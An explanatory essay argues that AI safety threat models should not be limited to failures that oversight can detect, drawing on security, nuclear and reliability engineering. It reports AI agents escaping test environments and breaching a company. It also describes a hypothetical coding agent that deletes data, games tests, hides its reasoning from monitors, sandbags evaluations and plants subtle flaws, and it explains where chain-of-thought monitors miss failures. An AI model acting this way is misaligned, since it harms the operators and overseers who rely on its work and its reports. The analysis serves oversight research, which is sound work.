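# Scoping AI safety threat models to the failures that oversight can detect

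## Threat models and the limits of oversight

A threat model states which failures or attackers a safety effort considers, how they could cause harm, and what the effort assumes about the system and its surroundings. Security engineers were writing threat models for internet protocols more than twenty years ago, and AI developers now write them for the ways an AI system could do damage. No threat model covers everything. In AI safety, failures that the available oversight would not detect do as much damage as those it would, but they are tempting to leave out because a developer can hardly test a monitor against an event that the monitor cannot register.

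### What a threat model contains

Most threat models have four parts: the assets worth protecting, the failures or attackers that could harm them, the assumptions about everything else, and the exclusions. Authors differ over where to begin. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, begins with the assets. The analyst selects particular data and models attack and defence around them. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, begins with the attacker's information, computing power and control of the system. For Rescorla and Korver, the purpose of a threat model is to identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope.

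An example in Rescorla's 2001 textbook *SSL and TLS* shows why threat models need exclusions. An unbreakable safe protects papers while they are locked inside, but someone can hide a video camera in the office and film them whenever the owner takes them out. The owner's secrets are then exposed even though the safe worked as intended.

An assumption can exclude failures from a threat model without being listed as an exclusion. Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at either end of a connection are uncompromised, which removes a whole class of attacks from their model. The same thing happens in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns an argument by Google DeepMind that a model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to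 pursue hidden goals covertly. The reviewers objected, among other things, that "Oversight is assumed, not evidenced", because the argument relied on effective reviewers and monitors but offered no operational evidence about them. If the monitors were weak, the argument left out every failure they would miss, without listing those failures as exclusions.

In security, the danger usually comes from an outside attacker. With AI, it may come from a user, an accident or the model's own behaviour. The broader term "failure mode", meaning one specific way a system can go wrong, is therefore more convenient.

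### What an oversight method does

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties. An oversight method is any means of detecting them, including audits before deployment, monitoring during training or use, and investigation after an incident. The definition doesn't cover responses to what is detected, such as blocking an action or alerting an engineer, which can fail separately.

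Chain-of-thought monitoring is a form of oversight in which an automated monitor, often a second AI model, checks the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor reads this text together with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it improves when the monitor is more capable or the model's reasoning is easier to understand.

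Korbak and colleagues concede that every known oversight method lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. An empty alert queue may therefore mean that nothing went wrong, or that misbehaviour occurred where no monitor was running, was observed by a monitor that failed to recognise it, or took a form that the monitor could not detect.

### Unmonitored, missed and unobservable failures

An unmonitored failure would leave a usable signal, but in a place where no monitor was running. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example, a composite of several business deployments. A language model began to write longer and longer responses, which took up storage and slowed the service for users. Response length is trivial to measure, but the team wasn't measuring it and had no alert on it. They found out about the problem three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets.

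A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical, so it deserves some caution, but if it is right, the gap in oversight was that the monitoring was not running.

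A failure is missed when its signal is collected but not recognised, either by the software that reads the data or by the people who read the software's output. In the same breach, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. The incident therefore involved one monitor that was not running and another whose alert had no effect. *Evaluation Blindness* makes the same distinction, treating missing alerts and alerts that reach the wrong team, or no team, as separate sub-classes of operational failure.

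An unobservable failure leaves no signal that a given oversight method could use, so a failure that is unobservable to one method may be observable to another. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can look benign if the model does its harmful reasoning in its activations, the internal numerical states from which it produces text. A monitor that reads only the text cannot observe such reasoning, but a method that examines activations might.

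Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For unmonitored failures, the developer extends coverage by logging the missing runs, switching the monitor on, and checking its alerts against a list of known failure types. For missed failures, the developer needs better recognition, which may mean a more capable monitor, clearer routing of alerts or more hours of human review. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better, and that reasoning models monitored better when they spent more effort on the task. These remedies don't help with unobservable failures, so the developer has to find a different signal, change how it builds the model so that a signal exists, or limit the harm without detecting the failure. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of failure it faces before spending money on a remedy, since a more capable monitor won't help with unlogged runs and more logging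 won't catch reasoning that never appears in a log.

Davies and Bearman's framework fits this division fairly well. It says chain-of-thought monitoring depends on five conditions: the reasoning text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, it must reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and monitoring with the text must work better than monitoring actions alone. Breaking any of the first three conditions damages the signal, and breaking the fourth means the monitor misses a failure. Davies and Bearman do not cover whether the monitor runs over all the relevant traffic, but they note that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, has exposed weaknesses there.

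In practice, it is hard to distinguish failures that a monitor missed from failures that no monitor could have observed. Korbak and colleagues had hoped that sufficiently difficult tasks would force a model to write down its reasoning, giving a monitor something to find. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitorability can fail even under those conditions, and leaves the mechanism an open question. The experiments used benign behaviours as stand-ins for dangerous ones and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they do not establish how often such failures occur in the largest systems. The results nevertheless mean that a developer reviewing an undetected failure may be unable to tell whether a better monitor would have found it.

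The set of failures that oversight can detect can also change between models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, compared with earlier models. A monitor that could detect a failure in one model may be unable to detect it in the next. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

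### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose a company uses an AI coding agent, a model that edits the company's code, runs commands and submits its changes to human reviewers. The agent has credentials for the live database. A monitor reads the agent's chain of thought and actions in every logged run and flags anything suspicious to an engineer. Some runs, started by developers on their own machines, produce no log. Before deployment, the company ran a safety evaluation to test whether the agent could do certain dangerous things, and the monitor read those transcripts too. Six things might go wrong.

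| Failure | What reaches the monitor | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting production data | The delete command, in a logged run | Detectable |
| Cheating on tests | Code written to pass the tests without solving the problem, often with reasoning that admits it | Detectable |
| Leaking a secret during an unlogged run | Nothing | Unmonitored |
| Adding a subtle flaw that reviewers accept | The flawed code, which looks ordinary | Missed |
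| Underperforming on a safety evaluation without saying so | Wrong answers, with reasoning that looks like an honest attempt | Unobservable |
| Many small shortfalls on work that is hard to check | Work that looks acceptable piece by piece | Unobservable |

A failure that oversight can detect can still cause harm. If a monitor flags a delete command a minute after an agent has run it, the data are already gone, and the company only finds out sooner.

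Cheating on tests counts as detectable because models have so often written about it in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning traces with phrases such as "Let's hack". But the classification depends on how the company trains its agent. An OpenAI post on chain-of-thought monitoring describes penalising agents during training for "bad thoughts" that triggered the monitor, and warns that this may not stop the bad behaviour. Davies and Bearman say this pressures agents to hide their intentions. An agent trained this way might keep cheating but stop writing about it. If the code alone did not reveal the cheating, this failure would move down the table.

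The subtle flaw is a missed failure because the evidence is in the submitted code, and a reviewer with enough expertise and time could find it. The company can't find the last two failures this way, at least through this monitor. A low score on the safety evaluation looks the same whether the agent could not do the task or held back. In a personal note accompanying the AISI report, Taylor writes that undesired traits are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of them, and gives the hardest of the team's deliberately constructed underperforming models as an example. The small shortfalls involve no concealed reasoning. The work is in plain view, but the monitor has no reliable standard for judging it, and no single piece is bad enough to flag. This placement is arguable, since the shortfalls might show up if the company paid specialists to redo a sample of the work and compared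 the results, but that would be a different oversight method with a different signal.

### Three places to draw the line

The word "safe" can describe a method or a system. The scope of a method's claim is the set of failures for which someone claims that one oversight method works. The scope of a risk assessment is the set of failures that the developer must consider before calling the whole system safe enough. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are applied. There are three positions on scoping, depending on which of these the developer restricts.

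The developer can restrict the threat model itself to what its oversight can detect. Rescorla offers the nearest thing to a classic defence of this approach. He warns that designers who won't say which threats they will ignore usually end in deadlock, trying to counter every possible threat, and he advises them to settle on realistic threats that the available tools can hope to counter. But countering threats is a wider category than detecting them. For example, a company can counter the deletion of its data by withholding the credentials, without detecting anything. Anyone who uses Rescorla's argument to justify a limit at detection therefore has to justify the step from threats that can be countered to threats that can be detected.

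Alternatively, the threat model can include every serious failure, detectable or not. This has a precedent in security too. Rescorla and Korver expect protocol designers to cope with an attacker who can read every packet on the network and "undetectably remove, change, or inject forged packets". But a developer may never be able to address every failure in such a threat model, which is the deadlock that worried Rescorla.

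The developer can instead restrict only the claim made for the method and keep the risk assessment wide. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggested a similar limit on the claim, under which it would cover only a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms and the safety case would not be treated as applicable where those mechanisms are absent. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside existing safety methods, and say that monitoring alone does not produce strong evidence of safety where a model has no need to reason in text. This approach requires somebody to carry out the wide assessment and readers not to mistake the narrow claim for the wide one. Korbak and colleagues warn of a false sense of safety.

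The choice of scope changes the verdict on the coding agent even though the agent and its monitor stay the same. Detection coverage is the share of relevant failures that an oversight method would flag, and the scope determines which failures are relevant. Counting each of the six failure types once gives the following coverage.

| Scope chosen | Failures in scope | Coverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
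| Threat model restricted to what the monitor flags now | 2 | 2 of 2 | Safe |
| Threat model restricted to what a better monitor on every run could flag | 4 | 2 of 4 | Not yet safe, with two gaps to close |
| Threat model with every serious failure | 6 | 2 of 6 | Not shown to be safe |
| Narrow claim, wide risk assessment | 2 for the claim, 6 for the assessment | 2 of 2 for the claim, 2 of 6 for the assessment | The monitor works as claimed; the agent is not shown to be safe |

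The first two rows give two readings of "what oversight can detect". One covers what the monitor catches today, and the other covers any failure that leaves a signal the method could use, which brings the leaked secret and the subtle flaw back into scope. If a developer adopts the restriction without saying which reading it intends, it is unclear whether half of its detectable failures are in scope.

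Counting every failure equally is crude, because a single leaked credential could harm the company more than a year of mediocre documentation would. A proper assessment would weight each failure by its likelihood and harm. Weighting could change the 2 of 4 and the 2 of 6, but the 2 of 2 would stay at 100 per cent with any weights, because the failures that could lower it are left out of the calculation.

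## Attackers that security models leave out

Security engineers routinely exclude some attackers from their threat models, usually because their product can't stop the attack, whether or not anyone would notice it. This is consistent with Rescorla's advice. Some of these exclusions have harmed the people who relied on the product.

### Attackers who already control the computer

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its security team explains in the *Chrome Security FAQ* why "physically-local attacks" fall outside the browser's threat model. These are attacks by someone who has logged in to the device as its user, or who can run software with that user's privileges. Such an attacker can replace the browser's program files, change its settings and read anything the account owns. The attacker could also remove any extra check in Chrome, because it would run on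 a machine they control. The team says every application has this problem. It also excludes computers infected with malware, because code running under the user's account can do whatever the user can, even if its author is remote.

Microsoft's browser team reaches the same conclusion about Edge. Its *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* begins with local attacks as an example of reports that don't qualify for a reward, and presents its concepts as applying to all modern browsers. This agreement makes it less likely that Google excluded local attacks for its own convenience.

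The exclusion leaves some protections to other people and other software. Chromium recommends full disk encryption against theft, separate operating-system accounts for people who share a computer, and a screen lock. Nobody covers the threat on public computers, but users can at least find that out, because Chromium recommends almost nothing for that case and tells them to assume that whatever they do there will become public.

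The threat model changes when the browser's abilities change. On most systems, an employee who gets around an employer's browser policy has not found a security bug, because the employee is a local user. On ChromeOS, the same bypass may count as one, because the browser is more closely tied to the operating system and can give stronger guarantees. In August 2019 the team also added fingerprinting, which websites use to recognise a particular browser without the user's consent. It treats fingerprinting as a privacy bug, and included it even though it admitted at the time that it did not expect to meet its goals immediately.

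Safe Browsing, a Chrome feature that warns users about dangerous websites, works mainly from a list of known bad sites. If a malicious site is missing from the list and loads without a warning, the team generally doesn't count this as a security bug, although users can report the site through a separate form. If the site is on the list and still loads without a warning, the team does count it. This policy limits what the team claims Safe Browsing can detect, but malicious websites remain in the browser's threat model. If a site exploits a flaw elsewhere in Chrome, the team still treats the flaw as a vulnerability and tracks it under the feature that contains it.

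The second decision concerns Chrome features that pass the content of web pages to an AI model, including text that the user can't see. An attacker can hide instructions to the model in that text, a form of indirect prompt injection. The team says the features may detect or remove invisible content, but that failing to do so is not a vulnerability, because catching every case would be impossible. That rule alone would have excluded a failure because the filter could not detect it. But the team still asks for reports of injections that lead to unintended actions or leak information, and it may treat those as security issues, so the harm that follows from a miss stays in scope.

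An exclusion is sound, roughly, if it is public, if someone else covers the threat, and if users don't think the product protects them from more than it does. Chromium's exclusion of local attackers meets the first condition well and the second fairly well, but it is less clear whether it meets the third. One of the most frequent reports the Chromium team receives is that the browser's developer tools can reveal a saved password. The dots that mask a password only protect it from someone looking over the user's shoulder, but evidently many people technical enough to open those tools expect more protection.

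### Enclaves and the person who owns the machine

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the memory it uses so that other software on the machine can't read it. This lets a customer run sensitive work on someone else's computer. According to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), the technology has been offered for nearly a decade as protection for cloud workloads, even against a malicious administrator, but its threat models have always excluded physical attacks.

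In 2025, two teams showed how much this exclusion mattered by defeating enclave protections with inexpensive hardware fitted between the processor and its memory. One team was from Georgia Tech and Purdue, the other from KU Leuven and Birmingham. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published another attack, TEE.fail, which worked on newer memory and against the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner has but an outside hacker rarely would.

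Customers usually can't inspect the machine themselves, so they rely on attestation, a signed report that the processor is genuine and is running the expected software. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical contents, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. Customers who relied on attestation, as they had been told to, therefore couldn't have detected the attack that the makers had excluded.

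Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research does not change the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post. Both companies were consistent, since neither had promised to stop these attacks. But Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

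Schneier's objection is strong because of how companies promoted the technology. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that none of the three chipmakers prominently disclosed the exclusion of physical access, and that their statements about the protection were sometimes confusing. The chipmakers and many of their customers emphasised that enclaves suit servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats. The article identifies more than a dozen other organisations whose public assurances were confusing, misleading or false. Moore, a security specialist with over thirty years' experience, said it was surprising that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

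The exclusion is technically similar to Chrome's, since anyone with physical access to the hardware has an enormous advantage in both cases. The chipmakers may be right that they can't remove that advantage at a reasonable price. But protection from the machine's operator is a large part of an enclave's appeal, whereas nobody installs a browser to protect a laptop from its logged-in user.

Whether someone else covers the threat also depends on the customer. A large data centre has locked doors, cameras and vetted staff, which may be enough. A network that lets strangers contribute their own machines has none of these, and the forum post concerns blockchain services of roughly this kind. The researchers demonstrated the attack on test installations of two of these services, not on live ones. Some customers add their own protection, such as Meta, which told the article's author that WhatsApp's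 use of AMD's enclaves includes safeguards that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. The chipmaker doesn't know whether the exclusion will be tolerable or disastrous for a given customer.

### Certificates that buyers read too broadly

Publishing the limits of an assurance doesn't help much if buyers only look at the certificate. Under the Common Criteria scheme, independent evaluators assess the security of computer products. A document called a protection profile can set out the security functions they look for, and an evaluation assurance level records how rigorously they checked. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) points out that a level 4 rating gives buyers more confidence than a level 2 rating that a product performs as advertised, but doesn't necessarily mean the product is more secure.

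After Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate, people soon mistook certification for proof that it was secure. The heading of a November 2002 mailing-list discussion, "Windows 2000 declared secure", is a fair example. In that discussion, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro (2002, *Re: Windows 2000 declared secure*) replied to a message in which Ron Luman II had explained that the evaluation level specifies only assurance, meaning which processes the evaluation followed and how rigorously. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) gave similar advice. The certificate showed that the product had the security features Microsoft claimed and that a buyer could configure it to meet a particular profile, but not that it would meet the buyer's own security needs.

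Shapiro later wrote a well-known critique of the Windows evaluation. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people linked to it whenever the scheme was in the news, and argued that they often overstated what a certificate shows about security. A university course, METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, is much harsher about the scheme, comparing buying software because it has a level 4 rating to buying a house without an inspection. The two sources differ on the value of the evaluation, but both say that buyers who don't understand it will be misled.

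Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification* told customers that certification contributes to confidence in the security of products. It does, but buyers can easily extend that confidence to attacks that the evaluators never considered, and vendors have little reason to correct them.

### Nuclear plants and the threat they must defend against

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat" for commercial nuclear power plants, which is the attack that a plant's private guards must be able to defend against. It specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The NRC issued the first one in the 1970s and revised it in April 2003 in response to the September 11 attacks. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, then examined the revision. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) raises the "fundamental question" of how far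 the threat reflected intelligence about terrorists and how far it reflected what the NRC thought plants could reasonably defend against.

NRC threat analysts began by using intelligence to screen each possible feature of an attack. They asked which groups had used it, how often and against what kind of target, and whether terrorists could easily obtain it. In January 2003, while still analysing the intelligence, they sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to several parts of it.

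| Part of the draft | The industry's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, the authorities would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | The analysts reduced it to the size the industry proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
| Certain weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against | The analysts removed several, and the commissioners removed two that the analysts had kept |
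| A violent insider | Equipment would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, and extra staff $5 million per site each year | The analysts kept it, and the commissioners allowed plants to reduce its likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

GAO concluded only that the process created the appearance of industry influence, and it noted that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted without any change in the intelligence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a stronger claim in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". The analysts did have threat-based reasons for some changes, for example that terrorists had rarely used certain weapons in armed assaults, and they kept the violent insider despite the cost. But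 the Department of Energy worked from similar intelligence on attacker numbers and vehicle bombs, and its own design basis threat for comparable facilities included weapons that the NRC's did not.

The commissioners' own decisions are harder to defend. The analysts had found good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. In their written votes, one commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy state, which plants do not have to defend against. Another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to meet it. GAO agreed that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable, but objected that they had no explicit criteria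 for deciding.

The NRC denied that it had acted arbitrarily. It told GAO that it had consulted the industry during the analysis to improve security quickly after September 11, and that it had since gone back to finishing a proposal before asking for comments. It also argued that the voting records and related memoranda explained the decisions well enough, and that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement.

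The argument about speed is reasonable. The argument about discretion is weaker, because GAO had asked for general criteria and did not want to bind the commissioners to a formula. Without such criteria, readers can't tell whether the NRC left a weapon off the list because it thought the weapon improbable or because defending against it was expensive. The difference matters because an improbable weapon can probably wait for the next review, while a probable one that the guards can't handle needs somebody else to deal with it straight away.

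Leaving a weapon out also weakened the evidence that plants were secure. The NRC tested plants with mock attacks, but the attackers could use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant could therefore pass every test without anyone learning how it would cope with the two missing weapons. The coding agent's perfect score with a monitor has the same limitation. GAO warned that because plants had designed their security around the design basis threat, their ability to withstand a real attack essentially depended on how closely the attack resembled it. The NRC had recently approved tougher exercises that went beyond that threat, but only for plants that had clearly succeeded in the first two mock attacks and volunteered for more.

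The NRC handled attacks from the air much better. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC's final rule, defines the threat by what private security forces should reasonably have to defend against, and it excludes airborne attacks. The campaign group Public Citizen challenged the rule, arguing that its scope should not depend on the abilities of private guards. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge, with one judge partly dissenting. The majority didn't have to decide whether the NRC had drawn the best line. Its review was narrow, and the law requires "adequate protection", not absolute protection.

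The stronger case for not requiring private guards to stop an airliner is that the NRC made other federal bodies, including the military, responsible for doing so and continued to study the risk. In March 2006 it ran an exercise with the FBI and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to confirm who would do what. Earlier studies had found that, in the worst case, a crash might start a sequence of failures leading to serious core damage or even meltdown. The NRC commissioned engineering studies of particular plants, concluded that a release of radioactivity affecting the public was unlikely, and required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions whatever their cause.

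If a security model excludes an attacker because another organisation is responsible, somebody has to keep checking that the organisation is doing the work. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, was reviewing security outside the fences of nuclear plants. According to GAO, the department had completed 14 of these reviews by December 2005, although there were 65 sites.

The nuclear case also casts doubt on the idea that a sound exclusion must be public. The NRC publishes a general description of the threat but withholds details of the weapons, since a list of what the guards can't handle would help a terrorist. GAO's auditors, who had access to restricted material, still found the unexplained removals and reported them in general terms. When there is a good reason to keep an exclusion secret, review by an outsider who can see it is a fair substitute for publication.

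GAO later closed its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had dealt with the first problem by taking the job of collecting industry feedback away from its threat analysts until they had given senior managers an initial assessment. For the recommendation on explicit criteria, GAO cited the 2007 rule, which added cyber attacks and waterborne bombs to the threat and clarified that the exemption for enemy states was meant for attacks that typically only foreign militaries could carry out. That clarification narrowed one ground for leaving weapons out. GAO's note on the closure lists no factors for deciding what private guards can reasonably be expected to face, which was the commissioners' other ground for removing weapons.

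## Counting faults that diagnostics miss

Unlike the NRC's commissioners, engineers who study equipment faults usually don't leave out a danger just because it is hard to deal with. Their standard methods include faults that nobody would notice, and often give them more weight than faults that would set off an alarm.

### Scoring a failure by how hard it is to detect

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a product or process could fail. The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. In the traditional version, it multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

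A high detection score is bad. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a 10 means that no known control can detect the failure. Its rule is to choose the higher number when a value falls between two, so doubt about detection raises the failure's score.

A failure with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 3 might score 2 for detection if the factory's checks would almost certainly catch it, which gives a risk priority number of 54. If no check would catch it, it scores 10 for detection and the number is 270. The undetectable failure gets five times the priority for the same harm and frequency, but a threat model restricted to detectable failures would leave it out.

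Multiplying the scores is hard to justify mathematically, because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. A failure scoring 9, 3 and 2 gets the same total, 54, as a much milder one scoring 3, 6 and 3. A high detection score can also inflate the total, as PTC's *RPNs* warns. A blemish with a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 3 scores 60 if nobody can detect it, so it ranks above the serious failure that scored 54.

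In the fourth edition of its manual, AIAG, a US car-industry body, suggested that teams should not rely mainly on the risk priority number (AIAG, 2008). In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, replaced the number with a method called Action Priority. The team looks up the three scores together in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority. The method emphasises severity first, then occurrence, then detection (Relyence, *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*). For a high-priority failure, the team must recommend better prevention or detection, or document why the existing controls are acceptable.

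Action Priority therefore gives detection less influence than multiplication did. That seems right, since a trivial failure doesn't become important just because it is invisible. But the team still has to list and rate a failure that it can't detect. If the team takes no action, the risk is unchanged and the Action Priority is not reduced, according to a correction to the handbook (AIAG, 2020).

### Hidden faults in a safety system

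FMEA only ranks failures, but engineers in the process industries also calculate how much hidden faults matter. For example, a sensor and valve that shut off the flow when the pressure in a vessel gets too high may not have to act for years. If the valve sticks, the plant keeps running normally, and the operators may not learn about the fault until they need the valve.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers who use it classify dangerous failures, those that would stop the system from doing its job, by how they are found. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) describes two kinds of test. A diagnostic test runs automatically and raises an alarm, and the failures it finds are called "dangerous detected". A proof test is a periodic check that the whole safety function works, and the failures it finds are called "dangerous undetected"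 because the diagnostics missed them. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the diagnostics detect.

Engineers want to know the average probability of failure on demand, which is roughly the fraction of time the system would not work if the plant needed it. For a single channel, such as one sensor and one valve with no backup, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives it as the rate of dangerous failures, both detected and undetected, multiplied by the average downtime.

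Undetected faults dominate the result because their downtime is so long. A fault that the diagnostics miss can occur at any point between two proof tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. Its contribution is therefore about

undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

Suppose the channel has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, diagnostic coverage of 90 per cent and a proof test every year (8,760 hours). The undetected rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, so undetected faults contribute 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044. The detected rate is nine times higher, but if engineers repair each detected fault within 8 hours, those faults contribute 9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8, or about 0.00007.

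Leaving out the undetected faults would make the system look about 60 times better than it is. On this number alone, the omission would raise the system's IEC 61508 safety integrity level from 2 to 4, the highest.

Counting only detected faults would also make worse diagnostics look better. If coverage fell from 90 to 50 per cent, fewer faults would be detected, and their contribution to the probability of failure on demand would drop from 0.00007 to 0.00004. An engineer who counted only those faults would report an improvement, although the true probability would have risen about fivefold, to 0.022. Similarly, if an AI developer restricts its threat model to the failures its monitor flags, a worse monitor can make the system look safer.

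Operators can sometimes avoid even the small contribution from detected faults. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, note that known downtime counts only if the plant keeps operating during the repair. If the operators shut the plant down when the alarm sounds, the broken safety system has nothing to protect, but they can't take that precaution against a fault they don't know about.

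The calculation so far assumes that the yearly test finds every fault the diagnostics missed. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications". The most convincing test of an emergency valve would be something close to an emergency, but deliberately upsetting a chemical process is often impractical or even dangerous.

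Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula that allows for imperfect tests. It splits the undetected faults into those that the proof test finds, which last on average for half a test interval, and those it misses, which last on average for half the system's working life. The figures below assume that the yearly test in the example finds 90 per cent of the undetected faults and that the system runs for ten years.

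| How the fault comes to light | Rate per hour | Average downtime | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 hours | 0.00007 |
| Yearly proof test | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,380 hours | 0.0039 |
| Neither | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 43,800 hours | 0.0044 |

Undetected faults now contribute about 0.0083 to the total, and more than half of that contribution comes from the 1 per cent of dangerous faults that no test finds. A better proof test, or replacing the valve every five years, would reduce the total substantially, while halving the repair time for detected faults would make almost no difference.

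The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) puts the last row in a separate category, "residual" failures, which covers the effect of an incomplete proof test. In the terms used for AI oversight, these failures are unobservable to both the diagnostics and the proof test. Those in the middle row are unobservable only to the diagnostics. Engineers have an estimate for the last row even though, by definition, none of their tests will find such a fault. A second channel would help with all three rows, but by less than multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities suggests, because one cause can disable both.

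### Risks missing from a nuclear model

Valve calculations cover failures that somebody has already thought of, but nuclear engineers also have to deal with accidents that are missing from the model. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combine their frequencies into an overall figure, such as the expected rate of core damage. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from risks not in the model, whether they are known and left out or unknown.

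Analysts may leave out a known risk because they believe it is negligible, lack the resources to model it, or have no agreed method for doing so, as with the ageing of equipment or the effects of how a plant is organised. The guidance accepts that such gaps exist. But if a gap could affect a decision that a plant's owner wants to justify with the assessment, such as changing a maintenance rule, the owner has three options.

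The reactor's owner can add the missing risk to the model, show with deliberately pessimistic assumptions that it is too small to matter, or change the proposal so that it doesn't affect the missing risk. For example, if the model doesn't cover accidents while the reactor is shut down, the owner can limit the proposed change so that it doesn't affect any equipment needed during a shutdown.

This last option limits what the owner may do as well as what the analyst has to study. The company with the coding agent could similarly prevent the agent from running on developers' own machines, where its runs aren't logged. Declaring those runs out of scope without preventing them would not reduce the risk.

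Drouin and colleagues also set rules for "screening", which means removing a hazard from further study. An analyst can screen out avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert. To screen out a hazard that could occur, the analyst may use a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and puts an upper limit on its likelihood. The analyst must document the reasons for any exclusion.

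One rule forbids analysts from screening out an accident just because operators might step in and recover the situation. Analysts must calculate how likely the operators are to succeed. Another forbids screening out a hazard on the grounds that the plant meets its design basis, because a full calculation might still find a risk too large to ignore. Applying the first rule would have exposed the untested assumption about oversight in DeepMind's safety case.

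The guidance also limits when human monitoring can substitute for missing protection. While a fire barrier is faulty, a plant can post a fire watch, a person who looks out for fires. This is reasonable if the likely fires grow slowly. If the main danger is a high-energy electrical arc, the guidance calls a fire watch ineffective, because the damage would happen too quickly for a person to prevent.

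None of this helps with risks that nobody has recognised. For those, Drouin and colleagues turn to other methods, such as safety margins, which leave room for the true risk to be higher than calculated. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) used the history of reactors and spacecraft to estimate how large such margins should be.

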